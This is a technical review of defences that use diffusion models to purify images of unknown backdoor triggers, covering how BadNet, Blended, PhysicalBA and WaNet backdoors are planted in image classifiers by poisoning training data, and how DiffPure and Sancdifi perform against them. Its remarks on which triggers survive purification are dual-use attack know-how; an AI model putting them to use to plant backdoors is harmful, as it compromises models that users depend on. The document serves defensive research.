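# Removing unknown backdoor triggers from images with diffusion models

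## Backdoor triggers, the defender's position and how diffusion models work

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally unless its input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier gives its usual answer for an ordinary photograph, but if the trigger is added, it returns the target label, which the attacker chose in advance. People who use models they did not train are the most exposed. Training a large network takes a lot of computing, so many companies and individuals send their data to a training service, download a trained network, or pay to query one on someone else's servers.

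A user who can only query a model cannot repair it but can change its inputs. Purification alters an image before the model receives it, so that a trigger stops working but the content stays recognisable. Several recent methods do this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The defender destroys part of the image with noise or blur, has the diffusion model regenerate what is missing, and passes the result to the classifier.

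### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, set up a typical attack on CIFAR-10. This standard test collection holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They pasted a random pattern of 2×2 pixels onto 5% of the training images (2,500 pictures), gave all of these the target label whatever they showed, and trained an ordinary classifier on the whole training set.

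The training procedure does not have to change. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels, and on those 2,500 images the four pixels of the patch predict the label better than anything else in the picture. The network still learns to tell frogs from trucks using the other 47,500 images. It classified 82.31% of untouched test images correctly, slightly more than the 80.15% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. When the patch was added, it assigned the target label to 99.98% of test images.

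A customer who measures a new model's accuracy on held-out images will not detect a backdoor, because those images contain no triggers. In *BadNets*, which gave the simplest attack its name, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found that on handwritten digits the error of their backdoored networks on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honest network. Some filters in the first layer of the digit network responded specifically to the trigger, and a network for reading traffic signs had groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the traffic-sign network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

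In that work, the attacker controls the whole training process. A much weaker attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a few images to someone else's training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training set. They poisoned a face-recognition system by adding 57 pictures of people wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses to a training set of about 600,000 images. The system then identified more than 90% of test faces wearing those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen.

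### What the triggers do to the pixels

Most triggers fit one formula, which Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, write as

x′ = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ k

Here x is the clean image, k is the trigger pattern, α holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊗ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where α is 1 and leaves it unchanged where α is 0.

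BadNet is the case where α equals 1 inside a small patch and 0 everywhere else. The patch always has the same colours and sits in the same place, usually a corner, which is a weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images with a 3×3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner, then moved the square by two or three pixels at test time. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. They used this finding to design ShrinkPad, a defence that takes little computation. It shrinks every incoming image by a few pixels and pads the border at random, which moves the patch. With a shrinkage of four pixels, the BadNet attack's success rate on one of their networks fell to 1.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.1% to 91.4%.

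PhysicalBA, the attack from the same work, removes this weakness. The attacker randomly flips, shrinks and pads each poisoned image during training, so the network learns to respond to the patch in many positions and at slightly different sizes. This brought the attack's success rate under ShrinkPad back up to 100%. When some triggered images were printed and photographed from near and far, PhysicalBA worked on every photograph, while plain BadNet failed.

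A patch trigger, fixed or movable, changes only a small part of the image, while an image-wide trigger changes all of it. In the Blended attack of Chen and colleagues, α has the same small value at every pixel, and k is a full-size picture such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or a field of random noise. At α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120, and similar shifts occur across the whole image. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training data, where a human might inspect it, and a stronger one during the attack. The choice of pattern matters for defenders, so Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, test random noise and cartoon characters separately and call the cartoon version Semantic Blended. May, Tatro and colleagues (2023), in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, use a related trigger, Invisible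 BadNet, which covers the whole image but limits how much any pixel may change.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, so it does not fit the formula. It starts with a coarse grid of 4×4 control points, gives each a small random displacement, and interpolates smoothly between them to get a displacement for every pixel. It then clips the result to stay within the frame. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its colour from a slightly shifted position in the original. The trigger is the displacement field, which is the same for every poisoned image.

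A network trained on warped images alone reacted to tiny pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which made the backdoor easier to find. Nguyen and Tran therefore added images warped by a randomly disturbed field and kept their true labels, which forces the network to recognise the specific field used as the trigger. On CIFAR-10 the attack then succeeded 99.55% of the time. When people inspected the images, warped ones fooled them 38.6% of the time, against 8.7% for images with a patch and 1.4% for blended ones.

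### What the defender can and cannot do

The defender here faces the hardest of the usual settings. They have black-box access to a third party's model, which means they can send it images and read its answers but cannot see its weights or training data. They also have no examples of the attack and no clean images collected for the task, which is called the zero-shot setting.

These limits exclude some strong defences, such as fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images because they are thought to carry the backdoor. In experiments by Li and colleagues, fine-pruning brought BadNet's success rate below 1%, but it needs both the model's weights and a supply of clean images. Changing the input needs neither, so Li and colleagues recommend it as the first choice for anyone using a third-party model through an online interface.

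The defender also does not know which inputs carry a trigger, so, as Yu and colleagues note, their method has to purify clean images as well as triggered ones. Any loss of accuracy from the defence therefore falls mostly on people who are not under attack. If one image in a thousand carries a trigger and the defence lowers accuracy on clean images by five points, that loss applies to the other 999.

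Detection is the main alternative to purification. A detector tries to decide whether each input contains a trigger and rejects those it flags. Images that pass go to the model unaltered, so a good detector barely affects ordinary users. Shi and colleagues object that a rejected image gets no answer, and some users need one. For example, a car that rejects an image of a stop sign because of a sticker is not much better off than one that misreads the sign. Purification tries to get the correct answer from the same backdoored model, but it can damage clean images.

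The black-box condition applies only to the classifier. The defender still has to trust the purification tools, and the diffusion model usually comes from a third party too. May and colleagues note that other researchers have planted backdoors in diffusion models. Most defences in this literature assume their tools are uncompromised, and Yu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for the image-tagging model in their system.

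### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and poisoned accuracy

Three percentages describe how well a purification defence works, all measured on the unmodified backdoored model with the defence processing its input images.

- Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly after the defence has processed them.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that still receive the target label after the defence.
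- Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images that receive their true label after the defence.

A defender wants high CA, low ASR and high PA. Low ASR does not guarantee high PA, because a model can stop predicting the target label and still be wrong. Shi and colleagues report figures that illustrate this for the PhysicalBA attack on CIFAR-10. They compare a plain blur, ShrinkPad, and their own method, ZIP, which blurs the image and then restores it with a diffusion model.

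| Defence | CA (%) | ASR (%) | PA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.30 | 98.73 | 11.20 |
| ShrinkPad | 82.84 | 90.50 | 18.37 |
| Blur only | 41.84 | 1.09 | 41.37 |
| ZIP | 80.10 | 4.33 | 80.33 |

The plain blur has the lowest ASR in the table, but it is close to useless because the model then misclassifies more than half of all images, triggered or not. On a 32×32 picture, the blur removes the patch and much of the object. ShrinkPad has the highest CA but stops almost nothing, because PhysicalBA trains the backdoor to survive that kind of transformation. PA reveals both failures here, but CA is still needed because some defences treat suspicious images differently from the rest, so the two accuracies can differ.

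Comparing ASR figures across papers requires checking whether they count test images that already belong to the target class. For example, one tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images show frogs. If the target label is "frog", a model that labels these images "frog" is correct, with or without the trigger. If researchers include them, even a perfect defence has an ASR of about 10%, or about 1% with 100 equally common classes. Excluding them lowers this minimum to zero.

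Both conventions seem to be in use. May and colleagues report that their defence leaves BadNet with an ASR of 12% on CIFAR-10 but 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10 they report 11%, while Li and colleagues measured 1.5%. May and colleagues do not state their rule, and the two groups used different networks, but figures so close to 10% and 1% suggest that they include the target class in the count. On that reading, their 12% is about two points above the best possible score. Their top-5 figures, which count an attack as successful if the target label is among the model's five likeliest answers, also need care. A top-5 ASR of 55% on CIFAR-10 is less alarming than it looks, because five answers cover half of the ten classes.

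PA can be above zero even when every attack succeeds. Without any defence, Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 100.00% and a PA of 10.00% for BadNet on CIFAR-10. If every attacked image receives the target label, the 10% classified correctly must be images that belong to the target class. ASR apparently excludes these images while PA includes them, because the researchers also report defended ASRs as low as 0.11%, which would hardly be possible if ASR counted the target class. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the undefended PA is 5.70%. A defence with a PA of 10% on CIFAR-10 or 5.70% on GTSRB is therefore no better on this measure than having no defence.

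Papers also define a successful attack in slightly different ways. In their work on face recognition, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85. Later work on purification uses a less strict test.

### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

In a diffusion model, a fixed forward process destroys an image by adding noise in many small steps, often a thousand. The model learns the reverse process, which removes the noise one step at a time.

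At forward step t, the recipe shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random values drawn independently for every pixel from a bell curve. A small number β_t, set in advance, fixes the amount. Writing α_t for 1 − β_t (a different quantity from the blending weight above), the step is

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) · noise

Nobody needs to run the steps one by one, because independent Gaussian noises add up to a single Gaussian noise. After two steps the original image carries the factor √(α_1α_2). The first step's noise has variance 1 − α_1, which the second step scales by α_2, and the second step adds 1 − α_2 of its own. The total is α_2 − α_1α_2 + 1 − α_2, or 1 − α_1α_2. The same cancellation works for any number of steps. If ā_t stands for the product of α_1 up to α_t, then

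x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original image and ε is one draw of Gaussian noise. As t grows, ā_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0, and the picture fades into static. When ā_t is 0.25, the picture has half its original contrast and lies under noise with a standard deviation of about 0.87, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. A trigger in the image fades by the same factor as everything else, and the noise covers it too.

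To go backwards, the model needs to know which part of x_t is noise. This is the job of a neural network that takes x_t and the step number t and returns a guess at ε, written here as ε̂. Training is simple: take a clean image, add a known amount of known noise, and penalise the network for the squared difference between its guess and the truth. Rearranging the forward formula then gives an estimate of the original image:

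x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) / √ā_t

In principle, one could stop at this estimate, but it is poor at high noise because many different images could have produced the same noisy image, and a network trained on squared error does best by predicting something like their average. Dividing by √ā_t also magnifies mistakes. At ā_t = 0.01, an error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger in the estimated image.

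The reverse process therefore moves back by one small step and asks the network again. Shi and colleagues give the step in its standard form, from the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM):

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) + σ_t · z

The bracket subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, and the factor in front undoes the slight shrinking of the forward step. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, with σ_t² = β_t(1 − ā_{t−1})/(1 − ā_t), so that the image has the amount of noise the network was trained on at step t − 1. The same step can be written as a weighted mix of the estimate x̂_0 and the current noisy image, plus the fresh noise. While the noise is heavy, nearly all the weight is on the noisy image, so the estimate changes it only slightly. At the final step all the weight is on the estimate and σ_t is zero, so the output is a clean image.

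A thousand steps means a thousand runs of a large network for each image, which is slow for a defence that has to process every input. The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) is a way of sampling that takes fewer, longer steps. It first computes x̂_0, then adds noise back to it, but only as much as belongs at some earlier step s:

x_s = √ā_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − ā_s − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · z

Most or all of the noise added back is the network's own prediction ε̂. When σ is zero, there is no fresh randomness, so the same noisy input always gives the same output. The formula needs only the value of ā at the destination step s, so s can be far below t. Shi and colleagues jump 50 steps at a time and finish in 20 network runs, without training a new network.

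The network learned from ordinary pictures, so it fills in missing detail with the kind of detail that ordinary pictures have. Shi and colleagues argue that the content of a photograph therefore tends to come back and the trigger does not, because faces, cars or buildings will usually resemble something in the training images, whereas a mosaic patch or a film of coloured noise will not. The argument is strongest for those two triggers and less obvious for a cartoon character, which is a picture in its own right, or for WaNet's gentle warp, which leaves an image that looks natural to most people.

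A reverse process that starts from pure noise would produce a realistic picture unrelated to the one the defender wants classified, so the defender has to keep some of the input to steer it. The simplest way is to add noise only part of the way and start the reverse process from there. The step at which the noising stops, called the noise level t*, determines how much of the picture and how much of the trigger survive.

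## Noising and denoising the whole image

The most direct diffusion defence adds noise to every pixel up to step t* and then runs the reverse process. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

DiffPure was designed to counter adversarial perturbations, not backdoors. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes for one particular image to make an untampered classifier get it wrong, and it must be faint enough to escape notice. A backdoor trigger that covers only a few pixels can be as bright as the attacker likes. This difference explains much of DiffPure's uneven record against backdoors.

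### The two steps of DiffPure

Nie and colleagues measure time from 0 to 1, so their t* = 0.1 corresponds to step 100 of a 1,000-step process. The defender applies the forward formula once, to jump straight from the incoming image to its noisy version at t*, and then runs the reverse process back to time 0. Nie and colleagues treat time as continuous and solve the resulting equation numerically. Over a short step of length Δt, the image changes by

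½ β(t) · [x + 2 s(x, t)] · Δt + √(β(t) · Δt) · z

Here β(t) is the rate of noising, z is fresh noise, and s is the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. A network that predicts the noise ε̂ also gives the score, because s = −ε̂/√(1 − ā). Substituting this into the formula gives the DDPM step again, apart from small terms and a slightly different amount of fresh noise.

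The classifier receives the result instead of the original image. The procedure doesn't depend on the classifier or the attack, so it suits a black-box, zero-shot defender. The defender has to choose only one setting, t*.

DiffPure did well against the attacks it was built for. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues let an attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range and compute gradients through the whole defence. With t* = 0.1, the classifier got 70.6% of attacked images and 89.0% of clean images right. The best earlier method that used no extra training data got 65.2% of attacked images right with the same network design.

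The best noise level, t*, varied with the attack. Under one attack, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy on attacked images from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. The best t* was about 0.075 for attacks that limit the total size of the change to the image, 0.1 for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels slightly. Nie and colleagues explain that stronger perturbations need more noise. (One sentence in the paper swaps the first two values, but its tables and this explanation fit this order.)

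The effect of t* on clean accuracy also depends on the task. On celebrity portraits, where the classifier only had to decide whether a person wore glasses, clean accuracy was almost the same at t* = 0.4 (93.9%) and t* = 0.5 (93.8%).

### What the theorems guarantee

Nie and colleagues support the noising step with a theorem. Suppose p_t is the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t is the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them measures how much evidence one sample carries, on average, about which distribution it came from. It is zero only when the two are identical. The theorem is

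∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. The divergence never rises as the noise increases. The forward process handles clean and attacked images in exactly the same way, and random noise cannot add information about where an image came from. The same reasoning covers the reverse process, so purified attacked images are no easier to tell from purified clean images than the noisy versions were.

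Nie and colleagues correctly conclude that for any small threshold there is a t* at which the divergence falls below it, but the noise may have destroyed the picture by then. The theorem holds for any two collections of images. If p is photographs of cats and q is photographs of dogs, the divergence between their noisy versions also never rises as noise is added. A defender needs the trigger to fade well before the difference between cats and dogs does, and the theorem does not establish that order.

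Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) also point out in *NADD* that the theorem does not guarantee that a purified image still belongs to its original class. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional distribution that has peaks at 1 and −1. After enough noise, a sample that began near 1 can follow the reverse path to −1. They call this purification error.

Nie and colleagues' other theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can lie from the clean image x. In terms of ā, the bound is

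‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √((1 − ā)/ā) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where ε_a is the attacker's perturbation, γ is −½ ln ā, C_s is twice the assumed maximum length of the score, and C_δ is a constant that grows with the number of pixels and the certainty required. The last two terms grow with t*, which is the paper's formal reason for keeping t* small.

The bound is too loose to help choose t*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at 95% certainty C_δ is about 81. On the schedule described below, the middle term alone is about 27 at step 100, 58 at step 200 and 100 at step 300. Two images on the −1 to 1 scale are at most 111 apart, so by step 300 the bound allows almost any output. The bound also includes the full size of the perturbation at every t*, so it cannot show that purification removes anything.

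### A 3×3 patch under noise

The divergence is easy to calculate for a single image and a single patch. The standard linear schedule raises β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so ā is about 0.90, 0.66 and 0.40 at steps 100, 200 and 300. Suppose a 3×3-pixel patch shifts each of its 27 colour values by 1, half the available range.

After noising, the clean image follows a Gaussian centred on √ā · x with variance 1 − ā in every value. The triggered image follows the same Gaussian centred on √ā · (x + p), where p is the patch. For two Gaussians of equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance, so

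D = ā · 27 / (2(1 − ā))

The table gives D in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It also includes an adversarial perturbation that shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 of the brightness range, the maximum in the CIFAR-10 test above. On the −1 to 1 scale, that is 0.063 per value, a sixteenth of the patch's shift. The "shift ÷ noise" columns give the shift in one colour value divided by the standard deviation of the noise added to it.

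| Step | ā | Patch: shift ÷ noise | Patch: divergence (nats) | Adversarial: shift ÷ noise | Adversarial: divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 2.95 | 118 | 0.19 | 53 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 26 | 0.09 | 12 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.05 | 4 |

At step 300 the divergence is still 9 nats, enough for someone who knew both the clean image and the patch to tell whether the patch was there about 98% of the time. It doesn't fall to 1 nat until around step 510, when the picture has only about a quarter of its contrast left and the noise is nearly at full strength. By step 1,000 the divergence is about 0.0005 nats, but by then the picture is unrecognisable too.

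These figures are upper limits on the theorem's divergence, because it compares whole collections of images and some clean photographs have an unusual corner. The overestimate is probably small for a mosaic of clashing colours, but it is larger for a plain white square, which could pass for a bit of sky.

Noise alone therefore does not hide the patch at any usable t*. If the patch disappears, the diffusion model must have replaced it with something more typical of photographs. An ideal denoiser would weigh the evidence left in the noisy pixels against how rarely such a patch occurs in ordinary pictures. At step 100 the evidence favours the patch by a factor of about 10^51, which no degree of rarity could outweigh. At step 300 the factor is only several thousand. A random mosaic in the corner of a frog picture is probably rarer than one in several thousand, so the denoiser would fill the corner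 with something else.

The adversarial perturbation also has a large divergence at step 100 (53 nats), yet DiffPure handles it well at that noise level. The divergence measures how detectable the perturbation is to an observer who knows its exact pattern. The diffusion model doesn't have that pattern and relies on how each neighbourhood of pixels looks. Within a neighbourhood, a shift of a fifth of the noise's standard deviation is too small to stand out, so the network removes most of it along with the noise. A shift of three standard deviations does stand out, and the network reproduces it as part of the picture.

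May and colleagues offer a different explanation for why diffusion should work on patches. A small patch is rich in high spatial frequencies (abrupt changes from pixel to pixel), and they argue that the forward process removes these fastest. Blurring does this, but the forward process in a diffusion model shrinks all frequencies by the same factor, √ā, and adds equal noise to each. Fine detail in a photograph vanishes first because it is already weak, whereas a bright patch has strong fine detail.

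### DiffPure on backdoored classifiers

May and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on this question as a baseline for their own method. They passed images through plain DiffPure at 10%, 20% and 30% of the 1,000 steps, then classified the results with a backdoored ResNet-50 image classifier. The trigger appears to be their 3×3-pixel BadNet patch. For each test set they used a diffusion model trained on that set's own clean images, which favours the defence. Their noise schedule also rises linearly, so if it has the standard endpoints, the three settings match the rows of the table above.

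| Test set | Loss of clean accuracy at 10 / 20 / 30% noise (points) | ASR at 10 / 20 / 30% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 / 5 / 9 | 90 / 14 / 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 / 31 / 47 | 42 / 1 / 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 / 2 / 13 | 99 / 47 / 9 |

Tiny ImageNet is a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. On the two CIFAR sets, the attack success rate (ASR) drops sharply between steps 100 and 200. Since the noise at step 200 still leaves plenty of evidence of the patch, the drop fits the view that it is mostly due to the model's knowledge of photographs. On CIFAR-10, an ASR of 11% is close to the 10% minimum under the counting rule apparently used.

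Clean accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size and the noise was the same. At step 300, the loss was 47 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 requires finer distinctions, such as those between maples, oaks and willows. Heavy noise destroys the details that separate these classes, and the diffusion model may then generate a convincing tree of the wrong kind. The top-5 results support this explanation. Losses on CIFAR-100 shrank to 2, 15 and 31 points by that measure, so the right class was often still among the top five.

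No setting in the table suits all three test sets. At 20% noise, 47% of attacks on Tiny ImageNet still succeed. At 30%, the defence lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 47 points. May and colleagues concluded that plain DiffPure was not enough, and their method adds strong noise only where a trigger seems likely.

Shi and colleagues tested DiffPure on larger images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at 256×256 pixels. The triggers were a BadNet patch of 9×9 random pixels and a Blended random pattern at 20% strength.

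| Attack | Defence | CA (%) | ASR (%) | PA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | None | 84.99 | 94.53 | 14.98 |
| BadNet | DiffPure | 78.85 | 91.41 | 18.11 |
| Blended | None | 86.14 | 99.85 | 10.19 |
| Blended | DiffPure | 80.63 | 43.82 | 56.68 |

Against the BadNet patch, DiffPure lowered the attack's success rate by three points and clean accuracy by six. Against Blended, clean accuracy fell by about the same amount, and the attack's success rate fell by more than half, to 44%, which is still serious. Shi and colleagues do not report the noise level, so a low t* may explain part of the failure on BadNet. When they blurred the images before applying DiffPure, BadNet's success rate fell to about 10%.

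Sun, Pang and colleagues (*Mask and Restore*, 2023) compared DiffPure with their own defence, which hides parts of the image and fills them in with a different kind of generative network. DiffPure was so slow that they limited the comparison to 500 test images. On CIFAR-10, with trigger patches from a single pixel up to 3×3, DiffPure lowered the attack's success rate from 99.0% to 16.2% with the DDPM sampler and 15.6% with the continuous-time sampler. With only 500 images, that difference is too small to show that either sampler is better.

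These figures are worse than the 14% that May and colleagues report at 20% noise, although they look similar. Sun and colleagues report that the undefended classifier gave only 1% of triggered images their true label, so they evidently left out images from the target class, and their ASR could in principle fall to zero. Their 16% is therefore 16 points above the best possible score, while the 14% of May and colleagues is about four points above the best possible score on their scale.

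Sun and colleagues enlarged each 32×32 image to 256×256 for a public diffusion model and shrank the output afterwards. The enlargement turns a 3×3 patch into a 24×24 square, which should make it harder to remove. It is unclear why the attack weakened as much as it did. Perhaps the diffusion model redrew detail in the enlarged picture, and shrinking it changed the exact colours the classifier responded to.

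The output images are consistent with the losses on CIFAR-100. On a face-recognition set, DiffPure altered expressions and facial features. On traffic signs, it sometimes failed to restore the digits, and the trigger pattern often remained visible. Errors in faces and digits matter more than similar errors in an ordinary photograph, because face-recognition systems rely on small features and a speed limit depends on a digit.

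### Why no single noise level suits every trigger

The size of the trigger is one reason. The 9×9 patch on Imagenette covers about 0.1% of the image, against 0.9% for a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10, but it has nine times as many pixels. If each value shifts by the same amount, the larger patch's divergence at step 300 is about 80 nats, three times that of the smaller patch at step 200. A larger square also gives the network more neighbouring pixels as evidence that something is there. The patch's share of the image is therefore a poor guide to how much noise is needed to remove it.

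The trigger's appearance also matters. A Blended trigger with a random pattern at 20% strength shifts a typical colour value by about 0.15, far less than a bright patch does. Across a 256×256 image these shifts add up to a very large divergence, yet DiffPure weakened Blended much more than BadNet, probably because independent random values closely resemble the noise that the network learned to subtract. However, the backdoored classifier has learned the exact pattern, so a faint residue can be enough to activate the backdoor, which may be why 44% of the attacks still worked. The Imagenette result for a random pattern may not apply to a Blended trigger that shows a cartoon character, because a cartoon does not resemble noise.

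A trigger that changes the overall colour is harder still to remove. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that alter them. Suppose a trigger adds a tint of 0.1 to every value of a 32×32 image. At step 300, the noise in any single pixel is much stronger than the tint, but it averages out over the 1,024 pixels, and the tint is still about 2.6 times as large as the remaining uncertainty in each colour channel's average. Many ordinary photographs have a slight tint, so nothing in the diffusion model's training would lead it to remove this one. Adding enough noise to hide the tint would also ruin the picture.

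Warping triggers such as WaNet may also need a high t*. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the attack that needed the most noise moved pixels slightly, roughly as WaNet does, but it computed a new displacement for each image. None of the three backdoor tests of plain DiffPure above includes a warp or a tint.

The defender also has little means of finding the right t*. May and colleagues could measure both columns of their table because they had planted the trigger and had the labels. A zero-shot defender can measure neither and has to choose t* in advance, from experiments on other data and attacks. The table shows that the same t* can be nearly ideal on one test set and far off on another. An attacker who knows the defence can also use a larger or smoother trigger.

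### Pairing more noise with a correction

Research on adversarial purification faces the same trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier defences were weak because they added little noise, in order to preserve the image's content. Their method adds much more noise in both the forward and reverse processes, and corrects the image towards the input during denoising to keep it from drifting away.

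The correction aims to keep the purified image at a distance between κ_min and κ_max from the input. The upper limit preserves the content. The lower limit is there because an attacked image sits near a boundary between classes, and much of the space immediately around it belongs to the wrong class. On ImageNet, with attacks that changed each colour value by up to 4/255, the classifier got 44.23% of attacked images right, 2.07 points more than the previous best result.

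The general lesson that a defender can add more noise if another source of information preserves the image's content should also hold for backdoors. The particular correction is less promising, because the input contains the trigger and the ring limits only the total distance between input and output. An output that redraws the background slightly and keeps the patch intact can satisfy the ring as well as one that removes the patch. This matters less for an adversarial perturbation, which the attacker has tuned to the exact image and which usually covers all of it, so small changes almost anywhere tend to weaken it.

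Part of the benefit of extra noise may also be specific to adversarial attacks. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it misleads attackers who compute their perturbation from estimates of how the diffusion model will respond. Nie and colleagues similarly found that replacing their random reverse process with a deterministic one lowered accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. A standard backdoor attacker does not compute a perturbation this way at test time, because the trigger was fixed when the classifier was trained, so randomness in the defence is not in itself an obstacle to them.

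Some purification methods steer the reverse process with the classifier's own prediction, to keep the image in its class. In the NADD paper, Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the attack has already fooled the classifier, this steers the image further into the wrong class. The warning applies more strongly to backdoors, because a backdoored classifier predicts the target label for almost every triggered image, so its guidance would steer the image toward that label. The correction has to come from the image itself, and it can help against a patch only if it excludes the patch, which requires some estimate of where the patch is.

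## Adding strong noise only where a trigger is suspected

Noise strong enough to remove a trigger patch also ruins much of the picture, and most of that damage is avoidable when the patch covers only nine pixels. Three defences therefore estimate where the trigger is and alter that area most. Sancdifi, from May and colleagues, adds noise to the pixels that matter most to the classifier's answer. SampDetox adds noise to the pixels that change most when the image is lightly noised and denoised. TRIM replaces one region at a time and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

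### Sancdifi: noise on the most salient pixels

A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it contributes to a classifier's answer. Many ways of computing one need the network's gradients, which a black-box defender cannot obtain. May and colleagues use RISE, which needs only the classifier's output scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of an image, send the masked copies to the classifier and record its score for each. To make a mask, they draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random number of pixels. With N masks M_1 to M_N, the saliency of pixel λ for a given class is

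S(λ) = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σ f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here f is the classifier's score for that class, M_i(λ) is how visible the pixel is in copy i, and E[M] is the average visibility. The result is roughly the average score over the copies that show the pixel.

A patch trigger stands out on such a map. Suppose each copy hides half the image, and the classifier gives the target label a score of 1 when the patch is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Every copy that shows the patch scores 1, so the patch's pixels have a saliency of 1. Only about half of the copies that show a distant pixel also show the patch, so that pixel has a saliency of about 0.5.

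Sancdifi uses 2,000 masked copies per image, which is a lot of queries to a paid service. It computes a map for each of the five most likely classes, because May and colleagues also wanted good top-5 accuracy. It marks the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each map and treats a pixel as salient if it is marked in any of them. On a 32×32 image this selects about 51 to 256 pixels, far more than the nine in the patch.

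Let A be 1 on the pixels that no map marks and 0 on the salient ones. The image then goes through a strong pass:

1. Add noise up to step 300, but keep the noisy values only where A is 0. Everywhere else, use the original pixels.
2. Run one reverse step on the whole image, then put the original pixels back wherever A is 1.
3. Repeat until step 0.

A light pass then reverses the mask. It adds noise to the remaining pixels up to step 100 and denoises them, while the redrawn pixels stay fixed. This pass is meant to remove triggers that cover the whole image. May and colleagues keep it short because they believe the diffusion model is worse at recovering the less salient features in the remaining pixels.

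The retained pixels guide the redrawing, so if the mask covers part of a frog, the network can still use the rest of the frog. However, in the algorithm as May and colleagues give it, the retained pixels carry no noise, whereas the network learned from images with equal noise everywhere. Inpainting methods, which fill in missing parts of an image, more often add noise to the retained pixels to match the current step. May and colleagues do not compare the two approaches.

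Stopping BadNet on Tiny ImageNet required adding noise up to step 450. On the standard linear schedule, the image at that step keeps about 36% of its contrast, so the model largely has to generate the salient pixels from scratch. The table gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, followed by the ASR in percent, for a ResNet-50 classifier. TrojanNN is an attack that optimises the pixels of its patch to excite chosen neurons.

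| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 2 / 12 | 10 / 1 | 7 / 3 |
| TrojanNN | 5 / 35 | 9 / 1 | – |
| WaNet | 5 / 1 | 14 / 2 | – |
| Invisible BadNet | 3 / 11 | 5 / 20 | – |

The clearest gain over uniform noise is on CIFAR-100, where Sancdifi lost 10 points of clean accuracy and uniform noise lost 47. May and colleagues show a CIFAR-100 portrait in which uniform noise destroyed the face and Sancdifi preserved it.

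On CIFAR-100, Sancdifi also kept the ASR for BadNet at 1% with two other network designs, although the loss of clean accuracy rose to 13 and 17 points. ShrinkPad, which shrinks and pads the image, had an ASR of 1% on ResNet-50 but 35% and 67% on the other two networks.

May and colleagues describe Invisible BadNet as their worst case, but 35% of TrojanNN attacks on CIFAR-10 also succeeded, and they do not discuss why. The 1% success rate for WaNet on CIFAR-10 is too low to include images from the target class. They built that attack with different software, which probably leaves those images out.

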